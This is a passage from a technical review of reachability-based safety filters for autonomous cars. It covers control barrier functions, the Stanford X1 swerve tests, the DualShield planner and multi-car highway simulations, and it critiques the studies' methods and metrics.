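Another way to give the controller more freedom is to let V fall while it is still well above zero. The idea comes from control barrier functions. These are functions that are positive in safe states, and a controller may let them fall only at a rate proportional to their current value. Engineers often design them by hand, which is difficult when steering and braking have limits. Choi and colleagues combined them with reachability analysis, which provides a systematic way to compute them. Applied to V, the relaxed rule is

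dV/dt ≥ −γV,

where γ is a positive constant and the rule must hold against the worst human action. V can then fall no faster than an exponential curve. With γ = 1 per second, for example, a V of 3.3 metres will still be at least 1.2 metres one second later, and it will never reach zero. When V is zero, the relaxed rule is the same as the original one.

In the car-following example with a gap of 10 metres, V is 3.33 metres when the robot car travels at 12 m/s and the human car at 8 m/s. With γ = 1, the rule requires −12 − 2u_r ≥ −3.33, so the robot car must brake at at least 4.3 m/s², compared with 6 m/s² under the original rule. The table shows the braking required at other distances, in m/s².

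| Gap | V | Original rule, always on | Relaxed rule, γ = 1 | Relaxed rule, γ = 3 | Original rule, only when V ≤ 0.05 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.67 m | 12 m | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 m | 7.33 m | 6 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 m | 3.33 m | 6 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 8 m | 1.33 m | 6 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 6.67 m | 0 m | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the original rule were always on, the robot car would have to brake fully behind a slower car 100 metres ahead. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that engineers typically deal with this excessive caution by activating reachability controllers only near the boundary. The relaxed rule can stay on all the time, and it intervenes earlier but more gently than the Stanford controller.

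The value of γ determines how early the robot car in this example starts braking. When it is faster than the car ahead, it has to start braking once V is less than the distance it covers in 1/γ seconds. At 12 m/s, that is 12 metres for γ = 1 and 4 metres for γ = 3. A very high γ gives almost the same behaviour as acting only at the boundary. Borquez and colleagues measured the effect of γ in the rocket simulation, using a penalty that combined control effort and distance from the landing pad. The penalty was lowest at a γ of about 1. Lower values greatly increased it by keeping the rocket far from the boundary, while higher values let the rocket get so close that it needed heavily penalised corrections.

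Choi and colleagues apply the rule to a new function, which they call a control barrier-value function:

B_γ(s, t) = the worst-case minimum of e^{γ(τ − t)} · ℓ(s(τ)), for τ between t and 0.

The exponential factor enlarges future distances, so the minimum is more likely to be the current distance, in which case the controller can choose from a range of commands. The factor never changes the sign of ℓ, so the safe set stays the same. In a simulation with a simple moving object, the controller reached its target with γ = 0.5, but not with the original value function. However, each value of γ requires a new computation, and where B_γ is below the current distance, the rule still permits only optimal commands.

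Borquez and colleagues show that the ordinary V also works, with any γ. The optimal avoidance command keeps V from falling, so it always satisfies the weaker rule. A designer can therefore keep the stored V and adjust γ while the car is driving. Their proof assumes that V is differentiable everywhere, which is often untrue. It also covers only a single value function, so it doesn't ensure that one command will satisfy the rule for several cars at once.

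Sahin and colleagues used the relaxed rule with γ = 3 to keep their full-size car on a track. Their controller needs neither a tangent nor the slopes of V. It considers 129 possible commands, which include the driver's own command, the most extreme ones, random variations and a recovery command from a second neural network. For each, it predicts the car's state a short time Δt ahead and checks that

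V(predicted state) ≥ max{ (1 − 3Δt) · V(current state), 0 }.

It then applies the command closest to the driver's among those that pass the check, or the recovery command if none do. This avoids linearisation errors, but the result is only as reliable as the network's estimate of V and the prediction of the car's motion.

### Several cars and the edge of the road

Wang and colleagues extend the minimally interventional controller to handle several other cars. Every car for which V is at most ε adds a constraint, and the robot car's command must satisfy all of them. Their simpler vehicle model makes each constraint exactly linear, so they don't need to approximate it with a tangent.

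The constraints can easily conflict, because an exact V leaves almost no choice of command even with one other car. If a car ahead brakes while another approaches quickly from behind, one constraint may require braking and the other acceleration. The program then needs slack, and it penalises only the largest violation so that it doesn't accept a large violation for one car to fully satisfy the constraint for another. The relaxed rule would make conflicts less common, because each car's constraint would allow a range of commands while its V is above zero.

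The edge of the road creates a similar problem. The two-car calculation assumes unlimited space, so the Stanford car could drive off the road to avoid the human car. Leung and colleagues tried two ways of preventing this. The first limits the car's sideways position at every step of the two-second MPC horizon. The second adds another reachability constraint, which becomes active when the value function for the car and a wall is at most ε.

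They compared the position limits and the second reachability constraint in simulation. The human car stayed in the left lane, and the robot car started in the right lane, already inside the unsafe set so that it would swerve right immediately. With the position limits, it steered smoothly back onto the road. With the second reachability constraint, it braked almost to a stop and then turned the steering to its 18-degree limit. With neither, it drove off the right side of the road, then overshot and went off the left side as it hurried to reach its target lane.

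The position limits worked better than the reachability constraint because the controller could spread the correction over two seconds. A wall doesn't move, so its future position is certain. The reachability constraint had no effect until the last moment, when only extreme commands could keep the car away from the wall. Leung and colleagues conclude that controllers should handle static obstacles with position limits rather than reachability constraints.

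That conclusion may be too broad. The two constraints they compared also differed in timing, since the position limits were always active and the reachability constraint was not. Sahin and colleagues kept a real car between track edges with a reachability constraint, but they used the relaxed rule, which acts earlier, and a model that allows for steering delay. For a car at moderate speed, position limits are still the simpler choice. The test car can stop from 15 m/s, the highest speed its controller allows, in about 1.7 seconds, so a two-second horizon is long enough. From 29 m/s, stopping would take about 3.4 seconds, longer than that horizon.

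Neither method ensures that the robot car can avoid the wall and the human car at the same time. It may be able to avoid either one alone but not both, for example when the human car pushes it towards the wall. A joint calculation would need two more state variables, the robot car's distance from the wall and its angle to the wall, which would be impractical on the original grid.

### Using V in the planner as well

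A controller that intervenes only near the boundary may have few good options left by then. Wang and colleagues therefore also add V to the planner's reward, so that the planner avoids situations such as being boxed in by other cars. The lowest V across nearby cars counts for 10% of the reward, and the planner's usual goals count for the rest.

*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a diffusion planner that needs no training data. The planner starts with random commands and gradually refines them into a plan. At each refinement step, it generates 2,000 variations of the current sequence of commands and simulates where each would take the car over the next five seconds. It then moves the sequence towards a weighted average of the variations, giving more weight to those that score better. The first plan takes 100 steps, but each later plan starts from the previous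 one and needs only five.

The planner's cost includes a penalty of 10 × max(−V, 0) at each time step, where V is the lowest value among the nearby cars. The penalty is zero outside the unsafe set and grows as the planned path goes deeper into it. This steers the planner away from the set but doesn't rule out entering it. To evaluate V along the planned path, the planner predicts that the other cars will keep their current velocity.

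A filter then checks the first command of the plan. It finds the command u that minimises

‖u − u_plan‖² + 10⁸ · σ²,

while satisfying a relaxed barrier rule for every car, with slack σ. The very large weight makes the filter use slack only when it has almost no alternative. The filter doesn't depend on the constant-velocity prediction, because the rule has to hold for the worst action available to each human driver.

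Yang and colleagues tested the system in 100 simulated trials of a U-turn across oncoming traffic, on a quarter-scale road. Two human cars approached, and each might yield, ignore the robot car or accelerate to get through first. The comparison included a nonlinear MPC planner and a diffusion planner that kept its distance from other cars but didn't use V. It also included DualGuard-MPPI, which uses V to reject unsafe plans and then to switch to an avoidance command.

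| System | Completed the turn | Collided | Time to complete | Jerk (m/s³) | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion without V | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s | 3.10 | 0.41 s |
| Nonlinear MPC | 0% | 0% | – | 0.10 | 0.38 s |
| DualGuard-MPPI | 80% | 0% | 7.39 s | 6.40 | 0.24 s |
| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s | 2.78 | 0.78 s |

DualShield was almost as fast as the diffusion planner without V and avoided all collisions. DualGuard-MPPI was also safe, but it took much longer to complete the turn and had more than twice the jerk. Its switching filter may explain some of that, although its planner also differs from DualShield's. None of the other systems uses V only for guidance or only for filtering, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

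The test was also easier than a worst-case game between equal cars. The reachability calculation used a one-second horizon and limited the human cars to turning at 10 degrees per second, compared with 60 for the robot car. The adversarial drivers accelerated but did not swerve. Even with a true collision rate of 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 100 independent trials.

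DualShield isn't yet fast enough for a real car. It took an average of 0.78 seconds to produce each plan, while the simulated car needed a new command every 0.1 seconds. Yang and colleagues expect that running more of the work in parallel on a GPU would shorten that time. DualShield's filter runs only after the planner has finished, so a real car would also need to run the filter separately at a higher rate, as the Stanford car does with its tracking controller.

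## Testing the system against drivers who defy the predictions

Leung and colleagues tested their controller on X1, the full-size Stanford car, while a person steered another car into its path. They report that X1 avoided collisions. But V fell below zero, which the theory rules out for a car that behaves exactly as modelled.

### The test car and its opponents

X1 is a steer-by-wire car, and a computer can electronically control its steering, motor and brakes. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors give its position to within a few centimetres, 100 times a second. The planner and the tracking controller ran on a desktop PC inside the car.

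In the main tests, a person drove a virtual car with a joystick, and X1's software received that car's exact position and speed. X1 was on a real track and had to swerve and brake with real tyres. Leung and colleagues reduced the mean speed in the traffic-weaving problem from about 28 m/s to about 8 m/s by shortening the road and making the encounter last a third longer.

They also ran some tests against a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car, fitted with a mast that X1's laser scanners (LiDAR) could detect. The mean speed was about 4 m/s, close to the limit for the small car with its mast in the track's crosswinds.

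None of the tests used a second full-size car driven by a person. Leung and colleagues describe the virtual and miniature cars as steps towards such a test. They mention "multiple" trials with each controller but don't give a number, so readers can't calculate a collision rate from their results. Even 20 trials without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of almost 14%.

### Three controllers and one swerve

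The person with the joystick drove carelessly, sometimes swerving blindly towards X1. Leung and colleagues compared three controllers: one that only tracks the plan, the switching controller, and their minimally interventional controller.

The tracking-only controller did not react to the swerve. The switching controller raised V as far as it could, and its sharp manoeuvre took the car well outside its lane. The minimally interventional controller also swerved and braked, but less. It stopped V from falling and then did little to raise it. In some of the faster trials, though, it too left the lane completely in one large, smooth swerve. Leung and colleagues added the road-edge limits to deal with this.

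The direct comparison is partly simulated. X1 drove one of the encounters with the minimally interventional controller and another with the switching controller. For each encounter, Leung and colleagues simulated all three controllers from the moment V first fell below 0.05 metres. The simulations kept the planned trajectory fixed, whereas the real planner keeps updating it. This probably makes the tracking-only controller perform worse than it would on the road, where the planner would eventually have adjusted the trajectory in response to the swerve.

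### The baseline that assumed constant velocity

The constant-velocity controller that crashed in simulation was a fourth design. It limited the robot car's sideways position throughout the two-second horizon to keep the robot car clear of the human car's projected path.

A straight-line projection always underestimates how far across a car will come while it is turning more and more sharply, as the human car was. For example, if the human car accelerates sideways at 2 m/s², the projection is a metre short after one second. The limits were therefore too loose for the first half of the lane change, and by the time they tightened, the robot car could no longer get away.

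In the same simulated encounter, the minimally interventional controller avoided both the human car and the edge of the road. Leung and colleagues also say that it stayed outside the backward reachable set. They later say that V fell below zero "in all cases", which conflicts with this, so they were presumably referring to their other tests.

This was a single encounter, and the baseline was bound to predict the human car's path badly. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found a similar result in a larger comparison, which used recorded traffic to simulate cars cutting in on a highway. A planner that assumed constant velocity collided in 18.18% of cases, while a planner that kept a fallback trajectory clear of the other cars' forward reachable sets had no collisions. The number of cases was probably small, since two collisions in 11 runs would give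 that percentage.

Leung and colleagues suggest that the baseline could use the interaction planner's most likely prediction instead of a straight line. The baseline would then be more accurate in ordinary encounters, but it would still account for only one way the other driver might move.

### Why V fell below zero

When the two cars started side by side at 8 m/s, V was about 0.5 metres. In one trial, it then fell to about −0.3 metres within a few tenths of a second.

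Most of that fall is consistent with the theory, because neither safety controller acts until V reaches 0.05 metres, so a swerve can first take V from 0.5 to 0.05. The remaining 0.35 metres conflicts with the theory, because from that point on the robot car should always have had a command that stopped V from falling.

In the virtual-car tests, X1's software knew exactly where the human car was, so tracking errors cannot have caused V to go negative. The tangent and the slack in the minimally interventional controller can't be the whole cause either, because V also went negative with the switching controller, which uses neither.

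Leung and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the assumption that the robot car can change its steering angle and its driving or braking force instantly. X1's steering takes almost two seconds to turn from full left to full right. (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, gave a figure of about one second for the same car, but the steering limit in the later paper works out at 1.8 seconds.)

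By a rough calculation, this could easily account for 0.35 metres. At 8 m/s, turning the wheels to their 18-degree limit gives X1 a sideways acceleration of about 7 m/s². With that acceleration from the start, the car would move 0.9 metres sideways in half a second, but it moves less than 0.2 metres if the wheels turn from straight ahead at 20 degrees per second. The true difference is smaller, because the seven-state model allows time for the car's body to start rotating. But a car that is about to change lanes may already be steering towards the human car, and if its wheels are turned 5 degrees that way, it needs another quarter of a second to straighten them.

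The steering limit should matter less on a real highway. At 28 m/s, a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s² takes only about 2 degrees of steering, which X1 can reach in 0.1 seconds. Running the tests at lower speeds made them safer, but it probably made this error larger.

The coarse grid may also have contributed, but Leung and colleagues did not measure how much each cause mattered.

### The same error when following a car

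The car-following example shows the effect of a delay more exactly. With the robot car at 12 m/s, the human car at 8 m/s and brakes that acted instantly, the critical gap was 6.67 metres.

Suppose the robot car's brakes take 0.3 seconds to act. The car covers 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 metres in that time, so the critical gap grows to 10.27 metres. Braking that builds up steadily over 0.6 seconds adds almost as much, about 3.5 metres.

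If the gap is 8 metres, the stored table gives V = 1.33 metres, and the controller treats the situation as safe. When the human brakes fully and the robot car responds at once, V falls at 12 m/s for 0.3 seconds and reaches −2.27 metres. It stays there while both cars brake fully, and the robot car hits the human's stopped car at about 5 m/s.

### Why a larger margin is not enough

One remedy is to raise ε, the value of V at which the controller intervenes. If V falls by 0.8 metres in 0.3 seconds, a margin of 0.05 metres lasts about two control cycles, and X1's steering can turn by only 0.4 degrees in that time. Leung and colleagues estimate that a margin above 0.5 metres might give the steering enough time.

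But V is only about 0.5 metres when the cars are side by side in their own lanes. With a margin larger than that, the controller would push the robot car out of its lane as soon as the encounter began, even if the human driver was being careful, and the two cars could never swap lanes. Even with a margin of 0.05 metres, the robot car in the road-edge simulations swerved away from a human car that was staying in its lane.

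V is this low because the model exaggerates how quickly the human car can turn. Using a larger margin to correct for the robot car's slow steering adds to that exaggeration. In the car-following example this would only lengthen the gap, but traffic weaving leaves no room for a longer gap.

A better remedy is to add both the robot car's steering angle and the human car's yaw rate to the model as states. Adding the steering angle alone would enlarge the set and make weaving even harder, while adding the yaw rate alone would shrink the set but leave the robot car's escape manoeuvres unrealistic. With both added, the nine-state computation would take almost eight months on the original grid.

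Another option is to keep the simple model and add a disturbance, an imaginary force or drift that always acts in the most harmful way. *DualGuard MPPI* (2025) did this for a miniature car, to allow for errors in the model and in the car's estimate of its own position. A disturbance with a fixed range adds no states to the model. However, it has to be large enough to cover the real delay, and it makes the unsafe set larger everywhere, even where the delay hardly matters.

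### Errors in perception

With the miniature car, X1 had to estimate the human car's position, velocity and acceleration itself. It did this by combining measurements from three LiDARs in a Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against a prediction from the previous ones.

The miniature car nudged into X1's path, and X1 swerved gently to avoid it. V again fell briefly below zero before the controller stopped it from falling further. Leung and colleagues call these results preliminary and describe only some of them as successful.

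V also depends on the human car's heading, which the filter did not estimate. If the heading has to be inferred from the direction of travel, small velocity errors matter a great deal at low speed. At 4 m/s, an error of 0.3 m/s in sideways speed changes the inferred heading by about 4 degrees. A filter also takes time to respond to a sudden swerve, because at first it treats part of the movement as noise.

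One way to allow for such errors is to treat the other car as a region instead of a point. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* enlarges the starting region of each forward reachable set to three standard deviations of the filter's estimate. In its simulations, the position measurements had a standard deviation of about 0.3 metres. Filtering reduces this error, but if the three-standard-deviation margin were still half a metre, it would use up all of V at the start of X1's lane swap. Perception errors therefore cause the same difficulty as a larger ε.

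At higher speeds the sensors may not be good enough. Feng and colleagues drove a radio-controlled car around a track at up to 1.5 m/s. Its LiDAR scanned seven times a second, and at the higher speeds its position estimates drifted so badly that the team had to use a motion-capture system instead.

### Finding the cause of a negative V

A negative V means that the human could force a crash from then on, not that the cars touched. Most drivers would not try, and the person with the joystick did not manage it. But once V is negative, the robot car's safety depends on what the other driver does next, which the method is meant to prevent. A test report should therefore list contact and negative values separately, and give the lowest value of V and how long V stayed below zero.

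To find the cause, engineers need a record of

- both cars' positions, headings and speeds, as estimated on board and as measured by accurate satellite positioning;
- V, its slopes and the best rate of change that the robot car could guarantee;
- the steering and force that the controller commanded, and what the car delivered;
- the planned trajectory, the slack σ and the times at which the safety constraint was active.

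All of these have to use the same clock, because at 8 m/s a 0.05-second offset between the two cars' logs shifts their relative position by 0.4 metres, which is more than the unexplained fall in V.

Engineers can then isolate each source of error by changing one thing at a time.

| Source of error | Test | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Simulate the exact equations used to compute V, with instant steering, the best robot commands and the worst human ones | V falls although nothing else is wrong |
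| Steering and brakes | Repeat the simulation with the real limits on how fast they act | V now falls further |
| Tyres and friction | Compare measured accelerations with those the model predicts | The car accelerates less than predicted |
| Perception | Recalculate V from the accurate positions of both cars | The two records of V differ |
| Tangent and slack | Check each command against the exact safety constraint | The controller accepted a command that lets V fall |

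Leung and colleagues found that simulations with the steering limit agreed fairly well with the track tests, and they recommend such simulations for trying out better models. They do not report a simulation with instant steering, which would have shown how much of the negative V came from the grid.

The shape of V over time also helps identify the cause of a failure. In the car-following example, a delay in the brakes makes V fall steeply and then level off. A perception error is more likely to make V jump when the filter corrects itself, and a grid error can make V drift even while the car is behaving correctly.

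Simulations from random states can measure errors in V more systematically, but the usual statistics are easy to misread. Feng and colleagues report a false-positive rate, which is the share of failing states that the network had classified as safe. In their stranded-vehicle problem the rate was 100%, although very few runs failed. Every starting state was safe by design, so all the failures came from errors in the learned policy, and the network had correctly classified those states as safe. Engineers therefore have to check whether a simulated crash came from a bad policy or a bad V.

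Repeated trials matter too. Sahin and colleagues measured how often their safety filter changed a professional driver's commands. Two consecutive drives with the same settings differed by 23 percentage points, whereas changing the assumed friction from 0.92 to 0.80 changed the result by only 4 points. With one drive per setting, they could easily have mistaken chance variation for an effect of the settings.

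Tests can also use an intermediate step between a joystick-driven virtual car and a real one. *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025) put a real miniature car on a track with a virtual opponent whose motion came from a recurrent neural network. Such an opponent can move more like a real vehicle than one that follows simple equations, and crashing into it still does no damage.

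### Later tests on real cars

More recent tests have used higher speeds and come closer to the limits of tyre grip. In most of them, the adversary is instead a driver inside the car, whose commands the safety filter can override.

The most demanding test, by Sahin and colleagues, used a professional driver and a model that allows for steering delay. Across all sessions, the filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time. Close to the boundary, it changed almost every command and often steered the opposite way from the driver. The car reached accelerations of 0.99 g.

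In separate sessions with an automatic controller, the measured acceleration still differed from the modelled one by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions. The car stayed on the track anyway, perhaps because the calculation also allowed for disturbances. Sahin and colleagues also gave the filter slightly wrong values for friction, and the car stayed within the boundaries each time. But they did not test the larger errors at which failures began in simulation.

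*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* describes a similar test on an oval track, also with steering and motor torque as states. The driver reached 13.5 m/s on the straights, and the filter slowed the car to 9.7 m/s before the turns. At one point the driver steered too little for a turn. When the researchers later simulated the driver's original commands, the simulated car left the track. Such replays are useful in any test of a safety filter because they show whether the filter was needed.

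A driver who reacts late poses a different problem from one who tries to crash. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, tested a full-size electric car that shares the steering with its driver. An obstacle appeared 15 metres ahead while the car was travelling at 12.5 m/s, which left 1.2 seconds before impact. Their network learned V from more than 300 recorded avoidance manoeuvres by four drivers, so the data include the real delays in the steering and brakes. However, the network's input doesn't include the current steering angle, so its estimate of V doesn't account for whether the wheels already point away from the obstacle.

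In the hardest version, the system did not act until a crash was almost unavoidable. It avoided the obstacle with both drivers tested, while a comparison controller scraped the obstacle with one. In simulations with a driver who responded weakly to the obstacle, the system succeeded 93.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% and 89.2% for two other learned controllers. Zhao and colleagues describe staying out of the unsafe set as a hard constraint, but the system still failed 6.6% of the time, so training did not fully enforce it.

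Feng and colleagues dealt with delay by adding a disturbance. Their miniature car received its commands over WiFi from a laptop, about 0.05 seconds late. With the filter, the car completed ten laps without touching the edge of the track, whereas it hit the edge three times on the first lap when the filter was off. At 1.5 m/s, though, a car travels only 7.5 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, compared with 60 centimetres at 12 m/s.

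| Test | Robot car | Speed | Challenge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues | Full-size | About 8 m/s | Virtual car swerves into its path | Avoided collision; V below zero |
| Leung and colleagues | Full-size | About 4 m/s | Miniature car swerves into its path | Avoided collision in the example shown; V below zero |
| Zhao and colleagues | Full-size | 12.5 m/s | Obstacle appears 15 m ahead | No collision |
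| *Boundary Sampling* | Full-size | Up to 13.5 m/s | Driver misjudges a turn | Stayed on the track |
| Sahin and colleagues | Full-size | Up to 20.8 m/s | Driver tries to leave the track | Centre of gravity stayed on the track |
| Feng and colleagues | Miniature | Up to 1.5 m/s | Badly tuned controller | Ten laps without a collision |

The track edges and the obstacle in the later tests did not move, so the filters never had to allow for another driver's next action. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* includes physical tests with other moving vehicles that behave in various ways, but with a one-tenth-scale robot car. None of these studies tested a full-size robot car against a full-size car whose driver was trying to hit it.

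## Measuring the cost in performance, with one other car and in traffic

A controller that swerves away from every car that comes near can avoid collisions, but it could never merge. Leung and colleagues therefore measured efficiency as well as safety in the trials with X1, and Wang and colleagues later did the same for a simulated car in dense traffic.

### Scoring the trials on X1

Both safety measures come from V. Total safety is

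S_total = ∫ V dt, counting only the times when V is zero or less,

and worst-case safety is the lowest value that V reaches in the trial. Suppose V falls steadily from zero to −0.3 metres in 0.3 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to recover. The worst-case score is −0.3 metres, and the total is −0.09 metre-seconds. A trial in which V stays at −0.05 metres for 1.8 seconds has the same total, although the human could force an overlap of only 5 centimetres. The two scores together distinguish a brief, deep violation from a long, shallow one.

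The efficiency measures use the g-force on the robot car, G = √(a_x² + a_y²)/g, where a_x and a_y are its lengthwise and sideways accelerations and g is 9.81 m/s². Average efficiency is one minus the average of G over the trial. A car driving straight at a steady speed scores 1, and a car at the limit of its grip on a dry road scores about 0.

Worst-case efficiency should reflect the largest g-force in the trial, but the paper's printed formula, the maximum of 1 − G, reflects the smallest. If G ranges from 0.05 to 0.8 in a trial, the printed formula gives 0.95. The minimum of 1 − G is 0.2, which matches the description. Leung and colleagues presumably plotted the minimum, since the printed formula would give almost every trial a score near 1.

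On these measures, the switching controller was the safest and the least efficient, because it often braked heavily and swerved sharply. The tracking-only controller was the most efficient, but its safety scores were lower and varied widely because it did not react to the human car, so its safety depended on what the human driver did. The minimally interventional controller was almost as safe as the switching controller and almost as efficient as the tracking-only controller, in both the worst-case scores and the scores for the whole trial.

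However, the safety scores depend on the same stored V that the controllers use. The switching controller always picks the command that should raise V most, so it would tend to score well even if V measured danger poorly. The smallest gap between the two cars' bodies would have been a useful independent check.

### What g-forces leave out

Leung and colleagues use g-forces as a proxy for control effort and passenger comfort. They mention the time to complete the interaction and the remaining tyre grip as alternatives, but report neither.

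Time matters because a car can score well on g-forces without completing its maneuver. If the robot car abandons the lane change and continues straight, its efficiency is nearly perfect, but it misses its exit. In the simulated U-turns used to test DualShield, one planner had no collisions and by far the lowest jerk because it never completed a turn.

Averaging also hides short, violent manoeuvres. One second at 0.8 g in a ten-second trial lowers average efficiency by 0.08, the same as a barely noticeable 0.08 g throughout. The worst-case score would reveal the difference if it uses the minimum.

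X1's accelerometer readings also leave out the robot car's effect on everyone else. In traffic weaving, drivers watch each other's movements to work out who will go first. If the robot car suddenly swerves away, the human driver may think it is giving way and then be surprised when it returns to its plan. A driver behind may have to brake. A test with one virtual car could not measure most of these effects.

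### Interventions against careful drivers

The robot car's caution may also reduce its performance when the other driver has done nothing wrong. In the road-edge simulations, a human car that kept its lane but drove slightly off-centre towards the robot car made the robot car swerve. A margin ε above 0.5 metres would rule out the lane swap.

The scores for X1 do not show whether a swerve was necessary. Needless and necessary swerves both lower efficiency, and neither affects total safety if V stays above zero. It would be more useful to measure how often the controller intervenes against ordinary drivers, but the main trials used a deliberately careless driver.

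Even a low rate of needless interventions would be noticeable in traffic. For example, if a car passes or is passed by ten others a minute and needlessly swerves or brakes for 1% of them, it will do so about once every ten minutes.

### Several cars at once

Computing one value function for a whole group of cars is impractical. Wang and colleagues use a model with five states for two cars, and each additional car would add three states, two for its relative position and one for its speed. A robot car and four neighbours would need 14 states, and a table with nine grid points per state would have about 23 trillion entries. Wang and colleagues instead compute V for one pair of cars and look it up separately for each nearby car.

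The controller then considers only commands that are in the safety-preserving set for every car near the margin, so that no pair's V can fall, and looks for the one closest to the plan.

An invented example shows how the intersection can shrink to nothing. Let a be the robot car's acceleration in m/s² and ω its rate of turning to the right in radians per second. Suppose that the car ahead and the car behind impose

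−a + 10ω ≥ 3 and a + 10ω ≥ 1.

If the robot car doesn't turn, it has to brake at 3 m/s² or more for the car ahead and accelerate at 1 m/s² or more for the car behind. It can't do both at once, but it can satisfy both cars' safety constraints by turning right at 0.2 radians per second while braking at 1 m/s².

If a car is added on the right that limits ω to 0.1, no command satisfies all three constraints, so the controller has to use slack. The smallest violation that is equal across the three constraints comes from turning at 0.15 radians per second and braking at 1 m/s², which lets all three values of V fall at up to 0.5 metres per second.

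In the boxed-in case that Wang and colleagues describe, a robot car has other cars all around it, and a collision is imminent if any of them swerves towards it. The robot car may be able to escape each neighbour alone, so each pairwise V can be above zero, but the escape from one car leads into another. The pairwise calculation doesn't account for this, because it treats the rest of the road as empty. For the same reason, having a command in the intersection now does not ensure that there will be one a moment later.

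Once the car is boxed in, the safety controller can only limit the damage, so Wang and colleagues also put V in the planner's reward. In one example, the planner without this term squeezed between two cars on its left, while the planner with it moved to the right-hand lane and avoided being trapped.

The term uses the lowest pairwise V, which is an imperfect measure of being trapped. A robot car with four neighbours scores the same as one with a single neighbour if the lowest V is the same. The term works to the extent that the cars boxing in the robot car are also close enough to lower V, which is probably common in dense traffic.

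### The highway simulation

Wang and colleagues tested these ideas in 20 simulated episodes for each combination of planner and controller. Each 30-second episode included 100 other cars. The planner ran once a second and the controller 50 times a second. The other cars followed standard traffic-flow models. They kept their distance using the Intelligent Driver Model and changed lanes using MOBIL, which accounts for the braking that a lane change would force on others.

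The planner searched a tree of possible futures using the same traffic-flow models as the simulator, not a learned predictor. It assumed average settings for every driver, while the simulator drew each driver's settings at random, so the planner made ordinary prediction errors. No simulated driver tried to cause a crash.

The main safety measure was time-to-collision, the time until two cars would touch if both held their speed. Wang and colleagues treated three seconds as the boundary between safe and unsafe. They also calculated the braking needed to avoid a collision as a share of the braking available, and did the same for steering. In the table, "braking sufficient" means the required braking was within the car's limits, and "minimal" refers to the minimally interventional version of each controller. The percentages are shares of the recorded samples.

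| V in planner's reward | Safety controller | Time-to-collision at least 3 s | Braking sufficient | Mean speed (m/s) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) | Controller intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 50.2% | 71.4% | 28.1 | 0.39 | 0% |
| No | V, switching | 99.6% | 97.7% | 21.1 | 5.94 | 51.7% |
| No | V, minimal | 99.9% | 98.8% | 21.0 | 3.47 | 63.2% |
| No | RSS, switching | 99.8% | 99.9% | 19.6 | 5.40 | 71.2% |
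| No | RSS, minimal | 99.7% | 100% | 21.1 | 2.60 | 67.2% |
| Yes | None | 95.6% | 97.5% | 22.6 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Yes | V, switching | 100% | 100% | 21.9 | 1.27 | 9.5% |
| Yes | V, minimal | 99.9% | 99.5% | 22.0 | 1.15 | 18.1% |
| Yes | RSS, switching | 99.6% | 99.8% | 20.3 | 4.07 | 55.0% |
| Yes | RSS, minimal | 99.6% | 99.8% | 20.3 | 2.79 | 57.5% |

Wang and colleagues propose using V in both the planner and the minimally interventional controller. Compared with the original planner without a safety controller, this increased the share of time with a time-to-collision of at least three seconds from 0.502 to 0.999. Mean speed fell by 22%, from 28.1 to 22.0 m/s. Driving ten kilometres of highway at the lower speed would take about 100 seconds longer.

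That probably overstates how much safety reduces performance, because the original planner was designed to be reckless. Its reward function added 1 for each step in the leftmost lane and subtracted only 1 for each step in collision. A sensible human driver would be a better baseline, and would presumably drive slower than 28.1 m/s in the same traffic.

### Why the planner should know V

Most of the loss in speed came from the planner rather than the controller. Adding V to the reward, without the safety controller, reduced the mean speed to 22.6 m/s and raised the share of time above three seconds to 95.6%. Adding the controller reduced the mean speed by only another 0.6 m/s.

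The car performed worse when the planner did not use V, the controller's measure of safety. It was slower, at 21.0 m/s, its mean acceleration was three times as high, and the controller intervened 63% of the time instead of 18%. A planner that doesn't use V keeps heading for gaps that the controller prevents the car from entering, so the car wastes time and effort on manoeuvres it cannot finish.

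Including V in the planner also removed most of the advantage of minimal intervention. Without V in the planner, mean acceleration was 3.47 m/s² for the minimally interventional controller and 5.94 m/s² for switching. With V, the means were 1.15 and 1.27 m/s², and the two mean speeds differed by about 0.1 m/s. Switching then had slightly better safety scores and intervened about half as often, probably because it pushes V well above the margin while the minimally interventional controller holds it near the boundary. For an engineer who can change the planner, the choice of controller seems to matter much less than whether the planner uses V.

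The comparison with RSS is less clear than Wang and colleagues suggest. They conclude that their minimally interventional controller is about as safe as RSS but faster and smoother. This is true when the planner's reward includes V. The car then averaged 22.0 m/s with their controller and 20.3 m/s with the RSS version. One reason for the difference is that RSS limits lengthwise and sideways acceleration separately, whereas the constraints from V let the car brake less if it turns more.

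But when the planner did not use V, the minimally interventional version of RSS was marginally faster than Wang and colleagues' method and had a lower mean acceleration, 2.60 m/s² compared with 3.47. They suspect that RSS did badly with the planner that used V because the planner and controller defined safety differently, which made the car alternate between following the plan and correcting it. If so, a fair test would also put an RSS term in the planner's reward.

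The paper reports no collision counts, which makes the safety results harder to judge. With the proposed system, braking was insufficient in 0.5% of samples, or about three seconds out of ten minutes of simulated driving. Steering could still have avoided a collision at some of those moments. Twenty episodes are also too few to compare configurations that all score above 99%.

### Filters that stop the car from finishing

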